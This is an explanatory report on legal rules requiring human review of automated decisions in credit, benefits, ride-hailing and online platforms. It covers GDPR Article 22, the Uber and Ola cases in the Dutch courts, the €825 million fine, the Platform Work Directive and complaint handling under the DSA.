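# Human review of automated decisions in credit, benefits and other fields

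## What a human review requirement is

A human review requirement is a legal rule that a person must take part in a decision a computer makes about someone, or must re-examine that decision on request. Such rules cover loans, welfare benefits, medical cover, and the platforms where drivers and couriers find work. They matter most for adverse decisions, meaning refusals, reductions, debts, suspensions and other results that harm the person. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). It restricts solely automated decisions, which are those with no human involvement or too little to count legally. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, connects the €825 million fine against Uber to this article.

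Much of the law in this area concerns how much human involvement in a decision is enough. That is hard to judge without knowing where in the process a person could have intervened.

### From application to refusal

Suppose someone applies online for a loan. The lender first gathers data. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of the EU's national data protection authorities, lists the typical data in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), usually known as WP251: the answers on the form, the conduct of earlier accounts, including any arrears, and public records of fraud and insolvency. A formula then turns the data into a score for how likely the applicant is to repay. The lender may calculate the score itself or buy it from a credit reference agency. Software compares the score with a threshold that the lender set in advance. If the threshold is 600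 and the applicant scores 580, the software marks the application as refused and the applicant gets an email.

People are involved throughout this process, but mostly not where the applicant needs them. Analysts chose the data and built the formula. Managers set the threshold at 600 rather than 570, probably based on how many defaults the lender can tolerate. Those choices decide thousands of applications, but the people who made them never looked at an individual application.

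A person could act at four points in this applicant's case. A clerk could check the data before scoring and notice that the arrears belong to somebody with the same name. An underwriter, the employee who assesses loans, could look at the score and see that it is low only because the applicant has never borrowed. After the software proposes a refusal, somebody could read the whole file before the email goes out. This is prior review, in which a person examines the case before an automated result takes effect. After the email arrives, the applicant could complain and somebody could reopen the case, which is later review. At any of the last three points, the reviewer may depart from the system's output, which is called an override.

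The Article 29 Working Party reads the GDPR as giving people the right to have errors corrected both in the records that went into a score and in the score itself. But these corrections don't reverse a refusal that has already gone out, so somebody still has to run the application again.

The Working Party illustrates the legal distinction with two versions of the loan decision. In one, a human decides whether to lend on the basis of an automatically produced profile. In the other, an algorithm decides and the applicant receives the answer "without any prior and meaningful assessment by a human". Article 22 covers only the second. The applicant gets the same email either way and usually cannot tell which one happened.

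Automated benefits decisions often involve no prediction. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, describes public systems that apply if–then rules. One calculates housing benefit from income and cost limits. Another checks whether a claimant meets every condition for unemployment benefit, then works out the amount and the payment period from past salaries. The reviewer of such a decision has little reason to question the formula, which usually follows the statute, but good reason to check the records. Biber also discusses the Swedish municipality of Trelleborg, which automated several kinds of welfare decision, and argues that people need to be able to intervene because the underlying data may be insufficient or wrong.

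### Scope, precondition and remedy

Human involvement can matter in law in three ways. It can determine whether a rule applies at all. Article 22, for example, does not apply when a real human decision-maker decides the case. Human involvement can also be a precondition, so that a refusal takes effect only after somebody has examined the case. Or it can be a remedy, where the automated result stands but the person affected can have a human review it.

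The same underwriter could carry out any of these kinds of review, so they are easy to confuse, but a sham review has a different consequence in each case. If review is a precondition for a refusal, a sham leaves the refusal open to challenge because the lender skipped a step the law required. If review is a remedy, a sham gives the applicant a worthless appeal. If review determines whether the rule applies at all, a sham that nobody checks lets the lender avoid the rule entirely.

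That last effect gives organisations an incentive to add human review in name only. A lender that refuses ten thousand applications a month by software must qualify for an exception in Article 22, tell applicants about the automation, the logic involved and the likely consequences, and in most cases offer human intervention to those who want it. If the lender pays a clerk to spend a few seconds on each file and click "confirm", and regulators accept this as human involvement, those duties no longer apply. Applicants also lose their right under Article 22 to ask for a human, because it covers only solely automated decisions.

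Even when human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22, the rest of the GDPR still applies, including the duties to have a lawful ground for using the data and to use it fairly. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna (2022) make this point in *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, a study of more than 70 court rulings, regulators' decisions and guidance documents. But they found that courts across the EU had often declined to apply Article 22 because of quite limited human involvement. For example, a Dutch questionnaire tested applicants for gun licences against ten psychological risk factors, such as impulsiveness and lack of empathy. In February 2020 a court in The Hague held that Article 22 did not cover the questionnaire because the licensing decisions were not solely automated.

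Adding a person can be a legitimate way to take a process outside a rule that covers only fully automated decisions. The Article 29 Working Party expressly allows an organisation that fits none of the exceptions to increase human intervention significantly, until the process is no longer fully automated. But unless somebody checks what the reviewer does, an organisation whose clerk just clicks through the system's decisions escapes the rule too.

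### Article 22 and its origins

Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna trace the idea of a human review requirement to the French data protection act of 1978, which barred automated decisions in court, administrative and private matters where the processing assessed human behaviour and drew a profile of the person. The act also let people learn and contest the reasoning that a computer had applied to them. In 1995 the EU put a similar provision into Article 15 of its Data Protection Directive, which member states had to write into their own laws. Belgium enacted a prohibition, while Sweden gave people a right to opt out. Regulators rarely enforced the rule, though the French regulator used it against the national university admission system and ordered universities to add meaningful human intervention.

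The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, replaced this patchwork with one text. For Article 22 to apply, three conditions must hold together.

1. There is a decision about a person, as opposed to a step that merely prepares or supports one.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing. This may include profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or likely behaviour, but need not.
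3. The decision has legal effects for the person or affects the person in a similarly significant way.

The effects are the easiest part in the fields this report covers. The Article 29 Working Party counts denying a social benefit granted by law, or cancelling a contract, as a legal effect. It says decisions about eligibility for credit or access to health services can have similarly significant effects, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a typical case.

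Defining a decision is harder. If an agency produces the score and a bank sends the refusal, it is unclear who made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice considered this problem in the SCHUFA case on German credit scoring. Risk selection, the use of a score to choose which people or files an official will investigate, raises a similar doubt. Slovakia's tax authority ran a system that used traders' sales receipts to build risk profiles of them, and its staff chose whom to inspect from the resulting list. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna report that in November 2021 the Slovak Constitutional Court found it irrelevant that the system did not itself decide on inspections. The court required legal safeguards for the automated assessment, but based them on the constitution and seems not to have regarded the assessment as falling under Article 22.

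There is also a dispute about whether Article 22 prohibits such decisions or only lets people object to them. The text gives people a "right not to be subject to" them, which could mean that an organisation may automate freely until somebody objects. The Article 29 Working Party reads it as a prohibition that protects people whether or not they do anything. Its best argument is that explicit consent is one of the exceptions, and nobody can sensibly consent and object to the same processing. Only the prohibition reading helps a refused borrower who has never heard of Article 22. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* adopts this reading in substance, telling the public that such processing is "permitted only" where an exception applies.

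The three exceptions allow an organisation to take a solely automated decision if the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent.

Lenders will naturally look to the contract exception. Speed and efficiency are not enough to meet it. In the Article 29 Working Party's view, automation is not necessary if another effective and less intrusive method exists. Volume can make a difference, however. The guidelines give the example of an employer with tens of thousands of applicants for one post, who may have no practical way to draw up a shortlist by hand.

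Consent has to be informed as well as explicit. In May 2021, according to Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, Italy's Supreme Court of Cassation considered a platform that gave people "reputational ratings" based on documents they had uploaded. The court held that joining the platform did not amount to valid consent if people did not know the logic the algorithm used to score them.

The most important exception for public bodies is authorisation by law. A benefits agency does not normally have a contract with a claimant, and a claimant who needs the money has little real choice about consenting. Estonia's Unemployment Insurance Act, for example, lets the unemployment fund grant or reject benefits by solely automated means after a search of state databases. The fund then tells applicants that the decision was automated and that they may be heard and request an internal review.

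The safeguards differ between the exceptions. Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires at least a right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. Article 22(3) does not cover decisions authorised by law. For those, the authorising law must itself contain "suitable measures", which the article does not list. The Article 29 Working Party treats human intervention as part of the minimum here too, but whether a claimant can reach a human depends first on what the national legislature wrote. Under every exception, an organisation may base a decision on sensitive data, such as health records, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it must have suitable safeguards in place.

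The text of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, criticised it for moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains the compromise draft that member states' negotiators produced in April. It kept the prohibition but loosened the contract exception, so that a lender would not have to show that only a machine could take the decision. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that final talks had to wait until the European Parliament settled its own position.

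### What counts as involvement

The Article 29 Working Party wrote in WP251, last revised in February 2018, that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The person who carries it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

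In the loan example, a clerk whose screen has no way to approve an application lacks authority. One who does not know what the score measures lacks competence, and one who sees only a name and the number 580 lacks the relevant data. All of these are token review, in which a person signs off without examining the case and so has no real influence on the result. Human involvement is meaningful when the person understands the case, weighs the system's output and can change the result.

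A reviewer's influence on a decision is hard to prove. WP251 sets no minimum time per file and no expected rate of overrides, and perhaps it could not, because a reviewer who never overrides may be approving decisions without checking them or may be working with a very good system. Organisations should, however, record the degree of human involvement and the stage at which it occurs in their data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. An inspector can then compare that record with practice. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna found that regulators and courts have also looked for indirect evidence in reporting lines, organisational structure and staff training.

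The Article 29 Working Party asks for slightly more from later review. The reviewer must again be able to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the person adds. The applicant may hold the only proof that the arrears belong to someone else, which a prior reviewer working from the lender's file would never see. The guidelines also suggest, as good practice, that the message delivering the decision include a link to an appeals process, with agreed timescales and a named contact. But later review reaches only the people who ask for it, and by then the refusal has already taken effect.

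WP251 is guidance from an advisory body, and courts can depart from it. Some legislatures have since written a test into law. The British version, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, requires assessors to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

A reviewer who meets all of these criteria may still fail to correct a wrong result because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other available information contradicts it. For example, an underwriter with full authority, proper training and the complete file might review a refusal based on a score of 580. The payslips show that the applicant's income doubled three months ago, which the formula did not take into account. The underwriter reads them, decides that the score must reflect something the payslips do not, and confirms the refusal. The underwriter examined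 the case and could have changed the outcome, so this is not token review. But the applicant is no better off than with the clerk, and the lender's records would look much the same in both cases.

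## Uber and Ola: drivers cut off by software

Between 2018 and 2022 Uber blocked or closed the accounts of drivers its software had flagged for suspected fraud or low ratings. Drivers without an account cannot earn money through Uber. Because Uber runs its European business from Amsterdam, complaints by drivers from Britain, Portugal and France went to Dutch judges or the Dutch data protection authority. The judges had to decide whether Uber's employees had really reviewed the software's findings. The authority, which fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026, dealt with accounts it believed nobody had reviewed at all.

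The court cases also involved Ola, a ride-hailing company like Uber, whose software deducted money from drivers' pay. The British App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) backed the drivers, as did Worker Info Exchange, which campaigns for workers' access to the data that platforms hold about them.

### How Uber closed an account

Uber's fraud detection started with a program called ERAF, which used dozens of rules to search for many kinds of fraud, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the 2023 appeal. Biber gives an example from Uber's explanation to the court: a driver who cancels many rides in a short time may be committing "cancellation fraud". But the driver may also have cancelled because the passengers didn't turn up. A rule that counts cancellations cannot distinguish the two cases, so a person would need to find out why the driver cancelled.

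Uber said that fraud signals went to its Operational Risk team in Krakow, whose protocols told employees to look at facts and circumstances beyond the software's report before they confirmed or ruled out fraud. Two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, and a third investigated if they disagreed, according to a news report carried by DP Tribune. On paper, this is far better than having a clerk click "confirm" on loan refusals, because the employees were told to look beyond the software's report and could clear a driver.

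Uber sent each of the four drivers in the appeal a message saying that it had closed their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Only one message described what the driver had supposedly done. Abdifatah Abdalla, one of six drivers in a separate case, also lost his jobs with the ride-hailing firms Kapten and Bolt because of Uber's accusation, as he explained in ITV's *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021).

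The software could also suspend a driver as soon as it detected possible fraud, before the Krakow team acted. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the authority found that the system automatically blocked drivers whose passenger ratings it classed as too low, and that persistently low ratings led to permanent removal. Uber denies that its software ever closed an account permanently on its own.

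### The default judgment of February 2021

On 24 February 2021, the Amsterdam District Court issued the first ruling against Uber, a default judgment in a case that Uber did not defend. Six drivers had asked the court to find that an algorithm had dismissed them. The court declared that Uber's decisions about their alleged fraud and breaches of its terms were based solely on automated processing. Zwenneblog (2022), a Leiden University law blog, reproduces part of this declaration. The court gave Uber a week to reopen the accounts and ordered it to pay €3,536.89 in costs, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021).

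The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, was surprised that Uber had not appeared in court. He pointed out in Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process* that bailiffs had served the summons and the judgment at Uber's Amsterdam headquarters. Uber answered that the same court had since ruled in its favour on similar issues, and that it would contest the judgment.

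The case is a poor guide to what counts as human review, although it made headlines as a victory over dismissal by algorithm. Nobody told the court about the Krakow team, so the court had no human involvement to assess.

### The contested rulings of March 2021

In March 2021 the district court decided three cases in which the companies did defend themselves. One concerned accounts that Uber had closed for fraud. The other two concerned the data that Uber and Ola held on their drivers.

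*The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that the fraud case depended on a rule of Dutch civil procedure: if one party makes a statement and the other does not contest it, the court treats it as proven. Uber described its Operational Risk team and how the team made decisions. The drivers claimed that the decisions were automated but did not contest Uber's description, so the court accepted it. The court concluded that the decisions had followed "meaningful human intervention", in the words of the law firm De Clercq's summary, *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

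Article 15 of the GDPR lets people see their personal data and, where a decision is solely automated, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Because the court had found human intervention in Uber's decisions, the drivers could not demand that information. But two of them won access to the data Uber had used to make the decisions, Computer Weekly reported.

Gellert and colleagues thought the fraud case was clear-cut because a whole team had taken the decisions. Two years later the appeal court disagreed. The district court had a description of how the team was supposed to work but no evidence that the team had worked that way in these cases. The court did not ask for any because nobody disputed the description.

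The drivers were badly placed to dispute it because they could not see what happened in Krakow and were suing for the information that might have helped them. In Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, ADCU and Worker Info Exchange made a similar complaint about the March rulings, that drivers had to show they had faced an automated decision before they could demand transparency about it.

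### The appeal of April 2023

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the fraud ruling for three of the four drivers. It cited Uber's own privacy statement, which confirmed that Uber made an "automated decision" when it deactivated users whom it had identified as fraudsters. The court also considered that the software used drivers' data to assess their performance, reliability and behaviour, which is profiling under the GDPR. The decisions clearly affected the drivers, because Uber had ended their contracts and cut off the work that came through the app.

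The remaining issue was the Krakow team. Uber gave the appeal court much the same account as it had given the district court, but this time the judges looked for evidence. Uber had not explained how any employee had influenced the decisions about these three drivers. The court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. Uber also had not made clear "what the qualifications and level of knowledge of the employees in question are", according to the judgment as quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*.

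According to WageIndicator's case summary *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases where the team spoke to a driver after a warning and a temporary block, then used that conversation to decide whether to close the account. The judges concluded that Uber had not shown its staff's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

The rule that two employees must agree did not save Uber. That outcome seems right, because two people can agree after reading only the software's report. Requiring a second person's agreement adds protection only if at least one of them has looked at something else.

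The fourth driver lost. Uber stated, and the driver did not dispute, that somebody had interviewed the driver in person before it closed the account. The court thought this made real human intervention sufficiently plausible. On the question of human review, the interview distinguished this case from those of the three drivers who won. An interview is good evidence because it can bring out facts that the software does not have, such as passengers who never appeared, and because it leaves a trace that both sides can confirm. The ruling does not establish that every adequate review needs an interview, since the court accepted one as evidence in a case where Uber had offered little else.

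#### Who had to prove what

The two courts reached opposite results on nearly the same account from Uber, and they differed mainly in what they required Uber to substantiate. Under Article 150 of the Dutch Code of Civil Procedure, a party that relies on facts normally has to prove them, so the drivers would have to prove that no human had really been involved. Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2023) raise the question of whether the appeal court had partly reversed this burden.

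The ruling can also be read more narrowly. The drivers had made a credible case with the privacy statement, the vague messages and the lack of any contact, and only Uber knew what its staff had done, so the court could reasonably expect Uber to back up its denial with details. According to BDK Advokati, the court found that Uber had not explained enough, which fits this reading better than a formal reversal. In practice, either reading suggests that a company that relies on human review should be able to show what the reviewer did in the individual case.

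Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, endorses a stricter test, under which a decision counts as solely automated unless the organisation can prove that a human intervened in the individual case in a way that would have changed the outcome. Mike finds that Uber's evidence does not show this. But the test does not fit the case of the driver whom Uber interviewed, where the court accepted that a human had intervened even though Uber closed that account too, in line with the software's signal. If organisations had to prove that a reviewer had changed the result, they could never show that they had properly reviewed a correct one.

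Mike also discusses a Portuguese decision of May 2021 on software that watched students through their webcams during exams and scored the likelihood of cheating. The university argued that professors made the final decision. The Portuguese data protection authority replied that the professors had no guidance on how to interpret the scores, so they might routinely approve the system's findings. Uber had written protocols, so it might have done better than the university on this point, but the Amsterdam court objected that the protocols did not prove what had happened to these drivers.

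The ruling leaves open the possibility that the Krakow employees investigated carefully and that Uber documented their work badly or chose not to reveal it. Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", including "meaningful human review", and stressed that the rulings covered only a few drivers deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

### Deductions, fares and the allocation of rides

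When Ola's software treated a ride as invalid, it imposed a financial penalty on the driver. The dispute in March 2021 was mostly about whether these penalties affected drivers enough to fall under Article 22. The district court held that they did, because they cut into drivers' rights under their contracts with Ola. It did not reach the same conclusion about Ola's earnings profiles, irregularity detection or trip assignment, because the drivers had not shown a sufficiently serious effect.

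The court ordered Ola to tell the drivers the main criteria behind the deductions and the role each played, so they could check whether the decisions were correct and lawful. Gellert and colleagues believed that no European court had recognised such a right to an explanation before.

In 2023 the Court of Appeal went further and ordered Ola to explain how it used earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" to allocate work. It also ordered Uber to explain how it allocated rides and set prices. A single fare makes little difference to a driver's life, but the court considered the pricing system as a whole, whose decisions across all passengers together determined what a driver could earn. Mike draws on rulings like this one to argue more broadly that automated steps that look trivial on their own can fall under Article 22 because of their combined effect.

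That argument is back before the Dutch courts. In the 2026 class action described in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, the claimant alleges that Uber breaches Article 22 by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides without human intervention, and argues that no exception applies. A person could hardly approve each fare while a passenger waits, so the quality of human review will probably matter less here than whether Uber can rely on an exception.

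### The explanation Uber owed, and the penalty

On appeal, the three drivers won the right to know how Uber had reached its decisions. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the rulings, Uber had to disclose the factors it had considered and their respective weight "at an aggregate level". In the parallel Ola judgment, the court added that the information must be complete enough for the person to understand the reasons for the decision.

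Uber and Ola objected that this would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters get around their checks. The court said these concerns could not justify withholding everything, because the companies could give a partial explanation without revealing their secrets.

Metikoš is less happy with the limits of the right. The court applied it only to solely automated decisions under Article 22, so the driver whom Uber had interviewed got no explanation of the software's logic. Metikoš argues that the English and French texts of Article 15 also allow a wider reading, and points to a 2020 decision in which Austria's data protection authority granted an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated. Under the court's narrower reading, a driver who gets a genuine review can lose the right to learn how the software raised the suspicion, even though that knowledge would be useful in the interview.

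Uber did not comply in the cases of two of the winning drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court held that it owed €584,000 in penalty payments, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to a press release from the drivers' side, ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*. Uber had supplied more information about its human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed, but none about the automated part of the decision. It again argued that the decisions were not automated. The judge rejected this, refused to cap the payments and thought it possible that Uber was deliberately withholding information to protect its business model.

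Uber kept to its original position in a public statement carried by *Uber slow on algo transparency* (2023). It said that specially trained teams had reviewed the flagged accounts, and that the court had confirmed that human teams carried out the review. The appeal court had objected that Uber had not shown that the reviewers' work made any difference, though people may well have handled the files.

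### The €825 million fine

The 2026 fine resulted from a complaint to the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, filed it on behalf of drivers in 2020 and added to it in 2021. There were 171 drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), led the investigation because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands.

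The drivers' complaint covered more than automated decisions. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes two earlier fines in the same dispute: €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring data outside the EU. The AP announced the largest fine on 21 August 2026, about six years after the drivers first complained.

The AP's decision covers incidents from 2018 to 2022. The AP found that Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers on suspicion of fraud, and had temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings. According to the CNIL's summary, these were automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". They affected drivers significantly because a blocked driver could not earn. The AP also found that Uber had told drivers too little about its automated decision-making, in breach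 of Article 13 of the GDPR, which lists what an organisation must tell people when it collects their data. Uber has since ended the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. On 8 October 2026 the Board reported that Uber had appealed and that there was no final court decision yet.

Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it did not permanently close such accounts without human review, and that it had "never automated permanent deactivation decisions", according to a news report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions*. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports instead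 that Uber "no longer" closes accounts permanently through automated systems alone. That wording suggests that it once did, but it is a reporter's paraphrase and would be unwise to treat as an admission. The appeal will have to settle what happened to drivers with low ratings.

Uber also argued that the fine was disproportionate because only 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That would come to about €6.5 million per driver. But the count of 126 covers one year of a five-year period and excludes drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud. The AP has not published a total for automated suspensions, so the fine per driver can't be reliably calculated.

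The fine and the 2023 appeal both concern Uber, fraud and Article 22, but they deal with different stages of the process. The appeal court examined permanent closures for fraud, which Uber said its Krakow team had reviewed, and found the evidence of review too weak. The AP's fraud finding, as the CNIL describes it, covers the temporary block. For that block, and for the deactivations over low ratings, the AP found no review whose quality it could assess. The €825 million fine therefore gives insurers and benefits offices very little guidance on how much time a reviewer needs or how often a reviewer should override the system.

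The fine may matter more for its effect on when a review has to happen. Uber argued in part that suspensions were short and that a person looked at the case before any account was permanently closed for fraud. The AP still treated the suspension itself as a decision with effects serious enough to fall under Article 22. If the courts uphold this, an organisation that suspends people automatically cannot assume that a later review makes the suspension lawful. It would need an exception under Article 22 or a person to examine the case first.

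### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has since addressed such cases directly in Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831. It requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. The rule protects self-employed workers as well as employees. It lacks the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, so a platform cannot defend an automated decision by arguing that automation was necessary for the contract or that the driver consented. Even a brief automatic suspension for suspected fraud would break the rule.

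The directive also addresses some of the weaknesses in Uber's evidence. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their automated systems. Those people need the competence, training and authority to override a decision, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. A platform that suspends or closes a worker's account must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

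A platform could still argue that two employees took the decision, even if they approve whatever the software reports. The requirements on competence and authority make that argument harder to sustain, but they do not guarantee that anybody looked properly at a given driver's case. Courts will probably have to ask for the kind of evidence that Uber failed to produce in 2023.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In a state that has not done so, a driver generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company and must use Article 22 instead. While the directive was still a proposal, James Farrar, ADCU's general secretary, warned that it would be a "pointless paper tiger" unless governments enforced it.

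Conditions in Poland suggest that a lot of enforcement may be needed. Fairwork (2026), a project that rates platforms' working conditions, examined seven platforms there. Babysits, Glovo and Pyszne.pl showed that workers had an effective way to appeal deactivations and other penalties. Fairwork found no evidence that workers at Bolt, Uber, Uber Eats and Wolt could reach human support within a reasonable time.

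## Appeals against removed posts and suspended accounts in the EU

The Platform Work Directive requires a person to decide before a platform suspends a worker. People who use social networks, video sites and online marketplaces get weaker protection from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services. Software may delete a photo or close an account on its own, and a person has to get involved only if the user complains. Enarsson (2025) concludes in *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised* that the DSA in effect requires platforms to mix automation with human oversight. But it leaves them a lot of freedom in how they divide the work.

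### From removal to complaint

Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post, makes it harder to find or suspends its author must normally send the user a statement of reasons that discloses any use of automated means. Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Internal complaint-handling system*, gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform for free. Users can also complain about losing the ability to earn money from their posts. People who reported somebody else's post can complain if the platform left it up.

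The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. Whatever it decides, it must give reasons and tell the user about the independent dispute bodies set up under Article 21. Article 20(6) requires suitably qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, and it forbids platforms to leave those decisions entirely to software.

Platforms make half of all initial moderation decisions without human control, according to the Commission figures in heise online's *50 million times right*. The share varies widely between platforms. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the decisions that eight large platforms entered in the EU's public database for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked about 91% of its decisions as fully automated. X marked almost none, which the researchers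 found implausible because X acted on the same day that users posted the content.

The GDPR may restrict some of these first decisions too. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, mentions that a Belgian court awarded €27,279.03 to Tom Vandendriessche, a member of the European Parliament whose posts Meta had secretly made less visible. The court relied on the GDPR's rules on automated decisions because the DSA did not yet apply when the events took place. Most comment deletions would probably not affect anyone seriously enough to fall under Article 22, but losing an account that someone relies on for income might.

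### How much a person must do

Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) that Article 20(6) does not require a person to look at every complaint, though that is the obvious reading. They point out that staff can supervise decisions without making each one themselves. Recital 58, part of the DSA's preamble, calls for complaint-handling systems that are "subject to human review where automated means are used", which they read as review of the system as a whole. On this reading, a platform could let software answer most complaints while experts check a representative sample and correct the software's mistakes.

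Griffin and Stallman's practical argument is that moderators are already overworked and have to meet quotas. If platforms gave them millions more files, automation bias and time pressure would lead them to approve whatever the software had decided. Griffin and Stallman would rather have a smaller, better-paid team that studies fewer cases properly. But they think people who lose their whole account should generally be able to appeal to a human and communicate with that person, except in cases such as spam.

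The sampling proposal is a sensible way to improve the software, but it fits the text of Article 20(6) badly. The article applies to "decisions", and each decision concerns a particular post or account. If software rejects a complaint that nobody sampled, that decision seems solely automated. If general supervision were enough to supply the human element, the ban on solely automated decisions would add nothing to the duty to supervise.

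Volume also does not appear to make human review impossible, though reviewing each complaint would be expensive, particularly in the EU's smaller languages. Griffin and Stallman note that YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, but Article 20(6) covers only the decisions that people contest. The largest platforms reported outcomes for about 45 million complaints in the second half of 2025. At ten minutes each, these would take roughly 7.6 million hours, or about 8,400 people working 900 hours each over the half-year. Facebook alone had 15,000 moderators worldwide, according to Griffin and Stallman.

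Neither the EU courts nor the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, appears to have ruled on how much human involvement Article 20(6) requires. Early cases in the EU courts dealt with other matters, such as Amazon's and Zalando's challenges to their designation as very large platforms, which brings extra duties (EU Law Analysis, 2025).

The most relevant national ruling concerns Article 17 of the DSA. Danny Mekić, a legal academic in Amsterdam, criticised a proposed EU law on child abuse material in a post on X. Other users then told Mekić they had trouble finding the account. Months later, X's lawyers confirmed that its systems had restricted the account because of the post, and that X had lifted the restriction after an internal review. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that X had failed to give proper reasons, and awarded Mekić $1.87 for the paid features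 the restriction had affected. X had argued that explaining every such measure would be disproportionate, but Leerssen reports that the judge found no basis in the DSA for that defence. A court might also reject a platform's claim that individual review of complaints is too costly, although the vaguer wording of Article 20(6) would give the platform more room to argue.

#### The Commission's case against Meta

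In October 2025 the European Commission, which was investigating Meta, provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram did not seem to let users explain their appeals or add supporting evidence, according to RTÉ. This would undermine even a conscientious reviewer, who would have only the post that the software had already assessed. Someone whose account Meta had suspended by mistake could not, for instance, attach a document to prove that a Facebook page was theirs.

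On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made a set of commitments from Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users will get a text box for their explanation and be able to attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

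These promises would let a reviewer see more, but they do not settle whether that reviewer will be human. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the campaign group Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to explain who will examine the new evidence and how much of that work it will automate. The Commission said that closing this part of the case was not a finding that Meta complies with all the rules on reporting content, and that it could open new proceedings. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that in early December the Commission had no proceedings open on Meta's moderation or complaint routes.

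### Complaints in the second half of 2025

The primary data are in the platforms' transparency reports, which the European Commission links from a single overview page. Since July 2025 these reports have had to follow a common template, and platforms published the first reports using it in February 2026. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the figures for the very large platforms. These platforms wholly or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45,325,694 complaints with a known outcome, or 39.1%. Without TikTok, the rate would be 35.5%.

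The average conceals very different results:

| Service | Reversed wholly or partly | Complaints (millions) |
|---|---:|---:|
| SHEIN | 93.5% | 0.51 |
| Google Shopping | 90.3% | 2.26 |
| Amazon | 67.1% | 0.43 |
| TikTok | 46.2% | 15.41 |
| Snapchat | 11.8% | 0.13 |
| YouTube | 9.6% | 7.01 |
| Google Search | not disclosed | 17.82 |

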